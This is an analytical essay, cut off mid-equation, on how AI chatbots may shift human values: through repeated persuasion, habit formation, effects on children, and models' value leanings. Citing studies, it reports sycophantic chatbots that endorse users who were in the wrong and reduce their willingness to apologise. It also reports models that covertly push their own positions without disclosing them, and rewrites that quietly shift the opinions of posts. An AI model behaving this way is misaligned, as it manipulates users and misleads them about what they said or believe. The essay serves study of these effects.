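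People who seek out an AI's opinion could move much further than the stealth group did. Suppose someone discusses the same moral question with an AI every eight weeks, each conversation shifts her view by 0.36 SD in the same direction, and the effect fades at the rate found in the social media trial. On average, she would be about 0.27 SD away from the view she would otherwise hold, which is more than a typical attitude moves in thirty years. If she stopped, she would drift back within months. This example probably overstates the effect, because the fifth conversation on a subject would probably persuade her less than the first.

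Familiarity might make people more receptive to an AI's advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Their sense of the AI's usefulness and of their closeness to it changed, mostly because of repeated use, not because the AI had personal information about them. Every group talked to an AI, so some of the change could have come from thinking about relationships every day. The paper also cites an experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice about health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

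The most important assumption is that every effect eventually disappears. A constant *r* describes people with settled dispositions. If even a small part of the effect were permanent, it would keep accumulating. If 2% of each period's effect were permanent and the rest faded as before, the total after thirty years would be 0.18 SD, about the same as the historical median. In the longest follow-up of overt persuasion, 14% of the effect remained after about ten months. If 14% of the stealth effect never faded, the total would be 0.97 SD, nearly as large as the change in attitudes toward same-sex marriage.

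That last figure is not a credible forecast. It assumes that the 195th round of remarks about a basic income would change as many minds as the first, although anyone open to the argument would have accepted it years earlier. An effect that lasts ten months may also still fade later. But the figure does show that the low ceiling of 0.046 SD holds only if none of the effect is permanent, and the experiment did not test whether that is true.

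In the social media trial, the view that social media does more good than harm moved only slightly (0.07 SD) and was back to about where it started within five weeks, but the belief that scientists consider social media harmful was still about 0.1 SD weaker after eight weeks. If changes in what people think experts believe last longer than changes in their own opinions, any permanent effect may consist largely of changed beliefs about facts and other people rather than changed values.

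To find out how much of the effect is permanent, researchers would have to continue the persuasion for years and then measure what remained several months after it stopped. Adding a later survey to an experiment like this one would not be enough. If 2% of the effect were permanent, that part would be less than 0.001 SD after eight weeks, and detecting it would take roughly ten million participants.

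## Do habits formed with AI change what people want from each other?

An AI system can change its users without arguing for anything. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister could ring a friend, but the friend may be asleep or take the sister's side, and will expect the same patience in return. A chatbot replies at once, usually with sympathy. If the reply makes her feel better, she is more likely to open the chatbot after the next quarrel and get less practice at turning to her friend. After some months, she may find her friend slow and argumentative by comparison. A habit like this can grow out of any conversation that goes well, whereas stealth persuasion needs a suitable topic.

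### The precedent of social media

Researchers have measured phone habits more carefully than chatbot habits. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) distinguish *habit formation*, in which using something now increases demand for it later, from *self-control problems*, in which people use something more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020, the researchers asked about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour that participants cut from this time.

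During those weeks, the paid group used the apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the control group. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that, so about 63% of the reduction in the first of these periods remained in the second. In the social media and mental health trial, an effect on an opinion faded at much the same rate (60% was left after three weeks), though the two figures may be similar by chance.

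The effect of a steady influence on a habit grows toward a limit, as it does with repeated persuasion whose effects fade. Suppose something cut a person's use by 56 minutes a day in every three-week period instead of just one. The reduction in each period would include the new 56 minutes, 19 minutes left over from the previous period's cut, 12 from the one before that, and so on. The total would approach 56 + 19 / (1 − 0.63), or about 107 minutes a day, nearly twice the direct effect. The fuller model used by Allcott and colleagues gives a similar multiple. Letting people set their own daily time limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, and in the model, self-control problems amplified by habit account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use.

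People did not endorse all of this use. Nobody paid them to set time limits, yet 78% of those who had the option set limits that constrained them and kept them for the whole experiment. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the option for three more weeks. People can also apparently see a habit forming without acting on it. Participants accurately predicted the after-effects of the payments, but those who knew that a paid period was coming barely cut down beforehand, even though that would have made the paid weeks easier.

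Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out in a later summary, *Digital addiction*, that habit formation is not harmful in itself, because it may reflect people learning how to get more out of a product. The effect of self-control problems also varied widely, adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became dominant on these apps, and its volunteers were not typical Americans.

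### Whom people would rather talk to

A chatbot can replace a listener as well as a search engine. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their preference. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

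The paper's counts of what people preferred beforehand suggest that five minutes with an AI did little to draw them away from each other. Of the 529 people in the AI group, 68% already preferred an AI before the chat, and that share rose by only about two points. Of the 415 in the human group, 62% had preferred an AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. Most of the gap therefore came from people who talked to a stranger and liked it better than they had expected. The questions asked before and after the chat differed slightly in wording, but hardly enough to reverse this.

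People's expectations of strangers help explain the result. Before the chat, they thought a human would be more supportive than an AI but also much more judgmental. After talking to a human, they rated human listeners 1.23 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale. Someone who always takes her troubles to a chatbot never gets the chance to correct that expectation. She might avoid people for years because she overestimates how judgmental they would be, even though she wants human company as much as ever.

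People who had wanted a human but got an AI also came to see AI as more supportive, rating it about as highly as AI's supporters had beforehand. But they did not rate the conversation as more empathetic or enjoyable than people rated their chats with humans. AI scored higher than humans on those measures only among people who had chosen it, although its replies showed the same level of empathy to both groups.

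Shi and colleagues also report a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both an AI and a person.

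| Assigned topics | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a person: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

According to the paper's abstract, preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. But the open-ended group's preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal group's, even though fewer than 10% of its conversations were about emotional support. Open-ended chat is the closest of the three to ordinary use. An occasional personal conversation may be enough to show someone that a chatbot is good at such conversations. The fall in the open-ended group's preference for people was not clearly different from the fall in the non-personal group.

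These are large changes for a month, although 72% of the personal group still named a person rather than AI. Converted in the same way as Gallup's figures, the personal group's preference for AI rose by about 0.35 SD more than the non-personal group's, while a typical attitude in the General Social Survey moves by 0.19 SD in thirty years. The researchers did not ask the question again after the month ended, so nobody knows how much of the change lasted. The groups also differed by 11 points at the start despite random assignment, though the statistical analysis adjusts for this difference. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis covers only the 981 who kept to the programme and completed the surveys.

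Other results from the same trial (Fang and colleagues, 2025) showed that heavier users were more emotionally dependent on the AI and reported socialising less with people, according to *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* by Gu, Chen and colleagues. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group that went without AI.

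### Agreement on demand

AI systems are less likely than friends to tell you that you were in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged that every one of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases, on average. The models date from around the time of GPT-4o, and newer ones may do this less often.

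The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such agreement affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI for eight turns.

People who discussed a real quarrel with the endorsing AI rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about 0.5 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were roughly twice as large in imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after the AI endorsed them, compared with 75% after it criticised them. People also trusted the endorsing AI more and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to it. The reply affected their judgment just as much whether they were told it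 came from a human or an AI.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they asked participants for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts so that views could change and nobody would be distressed. People may be harder to sway about more serious conflicts, such as a divorce.

These experiments compare flattery with criticism, so they cannot show the effect of flattery alone. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral AI for comparison. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Perhaps criticism caused much of the difference in the earlier experiments. However, the two teams asked different questions, and Cheng and colleagues had found that people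 often take a neutral reply as approval, so even a neutral AI can be a little sycophantic.

The more interesting result from Ibrahim and colleagues concerns expectations. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, a neutral or a challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it twelve times in three weeks. Compared with users of the neutral version, users of the sycophantic one:

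- were less satisfied with their real-life social contact (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, or 0.20 SD);
- felt almost as well understood by the AI as by people (a gap of 0.13 points, against 0.56);
- came closer to preferring AI over friends and family as a source of advice (by 0.37 points, or 0.19 SD).

Participants spent as much time with other people as before and did not feel measurably less understood by them. They seem to have been judging the same friends against a different standard. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants expect that a friend or relative would take more effort to understand them (0.18 SD). It also made them feel less need to discuss the matter further.

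It is unclear whether this effect grows with time. Over the three weeks, people felt increasingly understood by the AI, but the shift in whom they would ask for advice appeared early and then stayed about the same, which looks more like a quick adjustment than a growing habit. The researchers also chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, which made an effect more likely.

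Users may choose a sycophantic AI themselves. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Most of them said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. A company will therefore not get rid of sycophancy by letting users choose a personality.

### Five days of advice

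Most of these experiments look at what a person would do herself. Akbulut and colleagues, in their five-day study of relationship advice, also asked what is acceptable for people in general to do, which is closer to a question about norms. By the end, participants were more accepting of people turning to chatbots for care (up 0.45 points) and friendship (up 0.47), and of people telling a chatbot intimate things (up 0.74). Acceptance of asking a chatbot for advice, probably the least controversial of the four, rose by 0.17.

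This is suggestive, but every group in the study used an AI, so there was no group without AI for comparison. Participants had also just been paid to spend five days doing what the questions asked about, and they may have been reluctant to say that their own behavior was unacceptable.

Personalising the AI did not speed up this change or make people feel closer to it. One group used a chatbot that kept a memory of earlier conversations, a second used one that drew on a long questionnaire they had filled in, and a third used one that had no information about them. Both personalised groups were less inclined than the third to say that asking a chatbot for advice is acceptable. People whose chatbot had a memory revealed more about themselves as the days went on, but they did not describe their conversations as more intimate.

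People who used the chatbot with a memory or the one without became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, but those whose chatbot used the questionnaire did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot reciting facts from a form seems too much like a machine to replace a friend. If that guess is right, a more lifelike memory could make users more likely to turn to a chatbot instead of their friends, without making them feel any closer to it.

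### From the chatbot to the next person

People could carry the manners they practise on AI over to each other, which Gu and colleagues call *norm leakage*. A user who finds that an AI obeys curt orders, never takes offence and asks for nothing in return might gradually start to treat colleagues the way she treats the AI. They suggest that sycophancy makes this worse, because the AI rewards bluntness with praise.

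The best evidence they cite is from Tey and colleagues, who had 1,261 people work with GPT-4 and told some that it was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI wrote more demanding messages and afterwards judged an unrelated person's work 0.24 SD more harshly. As with the five-minute chats, we can't tell from this comparison whether the AI made people harsher or the supposed human made them kinder. If the supposed human made them kinder, we should expect AI to do harm only when it replaces conversations with people, not when people use it in addition to their usual company.

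In other experiments, the AI behaved badly. In economic games with 4,171 people, Harrell and Traeger found that playing with bots that refused to cooperate made people cooperate less with humans afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found that people whom an AI had treated unfairly were less willing to punish a human wrongdoer who wasn't involved. These results show that an AI's behavior can affect how people later treat each other, but commercial assistants are overly obliging, so the results don't show that everyday use makes people less cooperative.

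AI can also make people stricter about fairness. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues at Washington University used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. According to *Role Reversals*, in Communications of the ACM, players who believed that their choices would help train an AI rejected more unfair offers, at their own expense, because they wanted to teach it what is fair. Ho says that they kept doing so later, when no AI was involved, and calls the shift habitual, though they may also have wanted to be consistent. These players enforced the norm more when they were teaching an AI, whereas people in Zhang's experiment enforced it less after an AI treated them unfairly. A user's role seems to matter at least as much as the fact that she is dealing with a machine.

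The psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano argued in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* (2024) that habits should carry over from AI to people most strongly when people see a mind in the AI, because they then use the same mental habits for it as for a person. In their later study, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, as the theory predicts. But they had not been randomly assigned to see it that way, and they also tended to want company more.

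Carry-over within minutes is well supported, at least in laboratory tasks. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that it is conjecture that these effects accumulate into lasting habits, and Guingrich and Graziano's three-week experiment gives that idea little support. Some users may even become nicer to their colleagues by practising patience with a chatbot.

### When is a new preference a new value?

The people in the month-long trial may have started to prefer AI for personal problems because it was quick and easy, while caring about their friends as much as before. In the same way, a man who starts buying bread after years of baking it may still like home-made bread as much as ever. The shift would count as a change in value priorities only if people also gave companionship less weight in choices where a chatbot is no help, such as whether to drive two hours to sit with a friend in hospital or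 turn down a better job to stay near family.

A user's attitude to her habit is another clue to whether her values have changed. The people who set limits on their own phones had a habit that conflicted with what they wanted from life. The same is true of a user who talks to a chatbot every night but wishes she called her friends more, so her values have arguably survived. If after some years she no longer wishes it, she may have brought her values into line with her habits. Schwartz's evidence that people in jobs with more freedom come to value self-direction more makes this believable, since that change also starts with daily experience rather than argument. But none of the experiments on AI habits compared people's value priorities before and after.

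A norm could also change more directly. People apologise after a quarrel partly because others expect it. If AI convinced enough people that they had nothing to apologise for, those around them, including people who had never used a chatbot, would learn to expect fewer apologies and might offer fewer in return. The size of this effect depends on how often people ask AI about their quarrels. At the rates that Anthropic found on Claude, someone who has ten conversations a week would ask for guidance about a relationship roughly four times a year. That is a small share of their conversations, but it may include most of their serious quarrels.

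### Does AI itself come to matter morally?

People can also apply their existing values to something new, as some do with farm animals. The Sentience Institute's AI, Morality and Sentience (AIMS) survey asks Americans about the moral standing of AI. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis and colleagues report that moral concern for AI rose significantly between the 2021 and 2023 surveys. By 2023, one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient, and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. But 69% supported a ban on developing it.

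Personal use can explain little of that rise, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and fewer than one in five American adults had tried it by 2023. News coverage and public argument about AI reached far more people. The share who have tried ChatGPT has since more than doubled, so personal use could matter more now, but people who already see a mind in AI may also be keener to talk to it. To separate these two effects, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly, starting before they first used a chatbot.

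People who come to care more about machines do not necessarily care more about each other. Gu and colleagues summarise experiments by Kim and McGill in which AI agents that displayed social and emotional abilities made real people seem less human by comparison. Participants then became more tolerant of seeing those people mistreated.

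## Will children who grow up with AI hold different values?

The impressionable-years hypothesis holds that people mostly settle their views by early adulthood. If this is right, AI could have its largest effect on people who are still too young for most experiments. The persuasion trials enrolled adults. The General Social Survey interviews nobody under 18, so a child who is ten in 2026 cannot appear in it until 2034.

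### What children use AI for

In Britain, children are more likely than adults to use chatbots, according to *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), an announcement by Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 in August and September 2026, and 81% of those who went online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) reports that 53% of these users asked for help with schoolwork and 9% wanted company or someone to talk to. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 35% used a chatbot every day.

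American figures are somewhat lower. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots in autumn 2025. About one in five had used them for news, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026), a survey of 1,204 children, found that 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot by March 2026.

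Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend heavily on the definition. CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* describes an American survey in which 72% of teenagers had used one and 13% did so daily. But McStay (2026) writes in *Intimate functionality* that teenagers overwhelmingly choose ChatGPT and treat it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. The 72% therefore probably includes many who have only told a general-purpose chatbot about their day.

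Children still prefer people for the questions most closely related to values. Common Sense Media asked whom they would go to first.

| Topic | A trusted adult | An AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolwork | 58% | 23% |
| Health or body | 73% | 12% |
| Decisions about their future | 75% | 5% |
| Feelings or personal problems | 56% | 5% |

Many children consult AI about personal matters, even if it is not their first choice. Among those who use AI, 49% have asked it about decisions on their future and 37% have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, though only 13% discuss these at least once a week.

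AI may most influence children who have few people to talk to. Among children who often feel lonely, 14% would take their feelings to a chatbot first, compared with 3% of those who rarely or never feel lonely. A lonely child may have nobody who offers a different view, whereas religious adults who ask AI for moral advice also consult many other people.

### Do children believe machines?

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on children and robots, which predates today's chatbots. The experiment adapted a classic test of social pressure in which people judge which lines on a screen are the same length. Three small humanoid robots sat with each participant and often gave the same obviously wrong answer. Adults went along with wrong answers from other people but not from robots. Children aged seven to nine got 87% of the answers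 right when alone and 75% with the robots, and 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answers.

The robots swayed the children, but the children still answered correctly most of the time. Vollmer and colleagues did not test the children with human companions, so the experiment can't show whether a robot influences a child more or less than a classmate does. Children do conform to each other. In earlier research cited in *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, 42% of six- to eight-year-olds deferred to a majority of three classmates on a similar test.

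Children can also conform without believing what they say. The same paper describes an experiment in which children repeated adults' wrong answer about which line was longest. When they had to choose a line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit, they relied on what they saw. Some of the children in Vollmer's study may likewise have agreed with the robots out of politeness, without believing them.

Children usually consult a chatbot because they expect it to know the answer, and this expectation influences them more than pressure to fit in. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026) tested this kind of influence on 22 secondary school students. Each student worked through a geometry problem with a robot and produced evidence for the correct solution before the robot argued for a wrong one. Three students accepted the wrong solution at once, eleven accepted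 it after a debate, and eight never accepted it.

This result is striking given that the students had covered the material in class, but the study had no human tutor for comparison, and a confident older pupil might have persuaded just as many. González-Oliveras and colleagues also suggest, only as a hypothesis for a larger study, that students who often use AI may resist less.

Young children's moral views are harder to test than their grasp of geometry. In *The influence of observers on children’s conformity in moral judgment behavior*, 12 of 30 preschoolers said, before anyone had tried to influence them, that it was "not okay" to comfort a friend who had fallen over. The researchers suspected that the unhappy faces in the picture had confused the children, and dropped the question. Older children can also misreport their own behaviour. After a game in *Who will you imitate?*, children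 said they had copied a robot's odd movements more than the video showed, perhaps because they thought that was the right answer.

*How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) describes 180 conversations in which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested how chatbots respond to users who express antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. The institute classed about one in thirty replies from mainstream systems as high-risk, and problems were more common in longer conversations. Its researchers wrote the prompts, so the test doesn't show how often children have such conversations or what they learn from them.

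Hardly any research follows the same children long enough to see whether their values change. Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025) described the long-term effects of chatbots on children's development as unknown. Common Sense Media plans to repeat its survey, but with new children each time.

### Parents, friends and schools

Any influence from AI has to compete with that of people who can praise, punish and exclude a child. Even parents pass on less than one might expect. In 1965 the political scientists M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi surveyed American high school seniors and their parents. Party identification correlated at 0.47 between parent and child, so the parent's party explains about 22% of the variation among the children. On four policy questions, including prayer in schools, the correlations were below 0.35.

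A school and its social life can pull children away from their parents' politics. In the 1930s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied Bennington, a liberal women's college in Vermont whose students came mostly from conservative families. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with about 15% of those in their last two years. When Newcomb followed up with his original students some 25 years later, most had kept their liberal views. They had also tended to marry and befriend people who shared those views, so college alone may not explain why the change lasted.

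Textbooks can also influence political views. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced a new school curriculum in different provinces in different years. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), the economist Davide Cantoni and colleagues compared Peking University students who were among the last in their province to study the old curriculum with those who were among the first to study the new one. Those who had studied the new textbooks viewed China's political system more favourably and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended.

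Bennington students heard liberal opinions from their friends and could lose standing by rejecting them. A child has no such standing to lose with a chatbot, and her friends don't see what it tells her. AI is more like the Chinese textbooks in that respect, but a whole class reads the same argument in a textbook and has to learn it for an exam.

### What twin studies rule out

Genes also help to explain why people raised in the same home disagree. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins must be genetic. Researchers estimate *heritability*, the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences, as:

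heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

The political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing (2005) compared identical and fraternal twins on a broad index of political attitudes. They attributed 43% of the variation to genes, 22% to the environment that twins share, including their parents, and 35% to everything else, including measurement error. For party identification, genes accounted for only 14% and the shared environment for 41%. Twin studies can estimate heritability by doubling the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins, so correlations of 0.65 and 0.43 on a measure of conservatism would give a heritability of 0.44. This method overstates heritability if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones, and critics argue that they do.

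These percentages describe differences between people at one time and don't limit how much a whole generation can change. Genes explain about 80% of the differences in height within a well-fed population, yet South Korean women born in 1996 were about 20 centimetres taller than those born in 1896. Better food and health made nearly everyone taller, while the children of tall parents were still taller than their classmates.

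The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose half of a generation uses AI heavily, and heavy use moves some value by 0.2 SD. AI then explains only 1% of the variance between people (0.2² / 4), which fits easily within the 35% that neither genes nor family explains. If the other half starts using AI just as heavily, the whole generation has moved by 0.2 SD, but AI explains none of the differences between people, so a twin study done then would not detect its effect. A twin study would also count some of AI's effects as genetic if, for instance, children with an inherited taste for argument argued more with chatbots.

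Twin studies give one reason to doubt that early influence lasts. In 2009 Peter Hatemi and colleagues reported that genes had no detectable effect on political attitudes until about age 20. During adolescence, fraternal twins were about as alike as identical ones, presumably because they lived in the same home. After they left home, identical twins stayed similar while fraternal twins grew less alike. If parents' influence weakens this much when children move out, a chatbot's influence on a twelve-year-old could fade too, although she can keep using the chatbot after she leaves home.

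### How an AI generation would show up

The clearest early sign would be a change in the long-term trend in survey answers from people of the same age. Comparing 16-year-olds in 2030 with 16-year-olds in 2020 removes the effect of ageing, and earlier surveys show what change to expect without AI. Two existing surveys are suitable: the European Social Survey, which has used Schwartz's value portraits with people aged 15 and over since 2002, and the American study Monitoring the Future, which has asked high school seniors about their life goals since the 1970s.

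Children who were ten when ChatGPT appeared in 2022 will be 16 in 2028, so a large effect could show up in such surveys before 2030. The adult average would change much later, because new generations replace older ones slowly. In ten years, a gap of 0.2 SD between new adults and the people they replace would move that average by only 0.03 SD. Even if a gap appears at 16, nobody can be sure before 2042, when those children turn 30, that they have kept their distinctive views.

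The number of people needed depends on the size of the gap. The figures in the table are based on simple random samples and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Difference between two groups (SD) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 390 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |

A typical American attitude shifts by about 0.06 standard deviations (SD) in ten years. If AI doubled that pace, researchers would need roughly 4,000 teenagers in each group to detect the extra 0.06 SD, and more to account for uncertainty about the earlier trend. Large surveys that pool several countries or years could include that many.

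Working out the cause would be much harder, because values can change just as AI arrives without AI being the reason. Acceptance of gay and lesbian relations in the United States fell sharply just as ChatGPT appeared, for example. Politics is a far better explanation than AI, since the fall was mostly among Republicans and few adults had tried ChatGPT by then.

The first children to grow up with chatbots also had smartphones from an early age, and many missed months of school during the pandemic, so the effect of chatbots on their values will be hard to isolate. New laws will make this harder. The UK is preparing to bar under-16s from social media, as Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) notes, and McStay reports that the government announced a ban on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s at the same time. If British teenagers' values shift afterwards, it will be hard to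 say whether chatbots or less time on social media caused the change.

Schooling makes AI's influence on children's values harder to isolate, and it is also a route for that influence. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork, and that nearly two-thirds of them hand over some of the critical thinking. A pupil who never has to argue for a view she dislikes might become less tolerant of it, regardless of what the AI writes in her essay.

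Comparing children who use AI with those who don't would not show whether AI changes their values either. Common Sense Media found that 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Loneliness may have led them to AI, and it could itself affect their values. Comparing how teenagers' and adults' values change over the same years would remove influences that affect all ages equally, but it would also remove part of AI's effect, because adults use AI too.

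Schools offer a better opportunity, since 44% of the children who use AI do so on a school computer or tablet. An education authority could introduce an AI tutor in randomly chosen schools first and measure pupils' values before the tutor was introduced, when they left school and again at 25. Pupils in the other schools would still have chatbots on their phones, so the trial would measure only the effect of additional exposure to AI. It would have to start soon, before the other schools adopt similar tools on their own.

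## Can AI move a whole society in one direction, or hold its values still?

Suppose AI shifts each user's view on some question by 0.1 SD. If everyone moves towards approval, average approval rises by 0.1 SD. If three-quarters move towards approval and a quarter away from it, the average rises by 0.05 SD, and if half move each way, it doesn't change. A chatbot that only strengthened each user's existing view would leave the two sides further apart. It would also move the average towards the majority view, by 0.04 SD on a question that divides people 70 to 30. AI's effect on a society therefore depends on whether the main models push users in the same direction and on how much they adapt to each user.

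### What values do the models express?

USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* describes a research review by the psychologist Yalda Daryani and colleagues. The review found that models' answers tend to reflect the outlook of people who are Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. On moral questions, the answers favour individual freedom and fairness and give less weight to tradition, authority and community. Rahman and colleagues review audits that find a similar Western lean in commercial models, which persists despite translation, rewording and instructions to answer as someone else.

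The values a model expresses in everyday use also vary with the task and partly mirror the user's own, according to a study that Rahman and colleagues cite.

Models also underestimate how much people disagree. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) gave six models the profiles of 978 survey respondents, and the models' answers varied less than the respondents' own. A user who asks a chatbot what people in her town think may therefore get an answer that overstates how much they agree. That could affect norms directly, since norms rest partly on what people believe others think.

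### How far do models follow the user?

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, everyday manners, software choices and how much authority AI should have. They first made each model pick a side. Then, in new conversations, a user who leaned one way or the other asked for help thinking the question through.

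Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the side the model had picked. Suppose the model's reply scores +3 when the user leans towards that side and −1 when the user leans against it. The average, 1, measures the influence of the model's own pick, and half the difference, 2, measures the influence of the user's leaning.

| Model | On public policy | Replies that one-sidedly criticised the user's view (all topics) | Share of those that disclosed a view of the model's own |
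|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Followed the user | 27% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Followed the user | 29% | 8% |
| Ministral 14B | Followed the user | 13% | 6% |
| Grok 4.6 | Pushed its own pick | 40% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Usually gave no verdict | 54% | 42% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Usually gave no verdict | 19% | 0% |

On policy, three of the six models would mostly entrench users' existing disagreements. A push in one direction is more likely on moral dilemmas, where the models' own picks had the most influence, but only if the models pick the same side. Across all topics, replies criticised the user's position 46% of the time when it conflicted with the model's pick and 16% of the time when it matched. Users would often not notice the push, because 85% of these critical replies did not disclose that the model had a position.

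When Pradhan and colleagues asked for an argument, all six models could argue either side at full strength. They conclude that the differences between the models come from training, not ability. A company could therefore change them in its next release. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer both avoided verdicts on policy, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%. If Meta or another developer trained a model like Muse to express those positions, its influence could change as soon as the new version was released.

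### Editing what people say to each other

Social media platforms also use AI to rewrite or explain what people post. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered to improve its users' posts, and X has a button that asks Grok to explain a post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether such editing preserves opinions. They gave nine models from five families human-written texts on 13 topics, told them to keep the author's voice and meaning, and asked them to draft or improve a post. Software scored each original and its new version from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis leaves out rewrites that switched sides, because an author would be unlikely to publish those.

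The models still shifted the opinions, mostly in similar directions across model families, for example towards gun control and against atheism. This bias correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinion a model gave when asked directly. The models wrote favourable statements about atheism, for instance, but made other people's posts about it less favourable.

Some of this may reflect a tendency to write positively rather than a political lean. When Google's Gemma model rewrote real tweets to improve them, it made them more favourable on every topic except atheism, including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The scores also come from software, and readers might not notice such small differences.

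### From one edit to a whole network

A small bias can grow if people learn what others think from edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by adding an AI to a theory of opinion that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Opinions run from 0 to 1. In each round, a person's opinion becomes a mix of her starting opinion and the opinions in the posts she reads:

next opinion = *s* × starting opinion + (1 − *s*) × average opinion in the posts she reads

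The AI has already edited those posts:

opinion in an edited post = *m* × author's opinion + (1 − *m*) × *v*

- *s* is stubbornness, the weight a person keeps on her starting opinion. At 1, nobody can influence her.
- *m* is the AI's fidelity, the weight that the author's opinion keeps in the edited post. At 1, the edit changes nothing.
- *v* is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. It pulls every other opinion towards this point.

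Suppose everyone starts at the same opinion, *x*₀. Opinions stop moving when the next opinion equals the current one, *x*, which means that *x* = *s* *x*₀ + (1 − *s*)[*m* *x* + (1 − *m*)*v*]. Solving for *x* gives the equilibrium:

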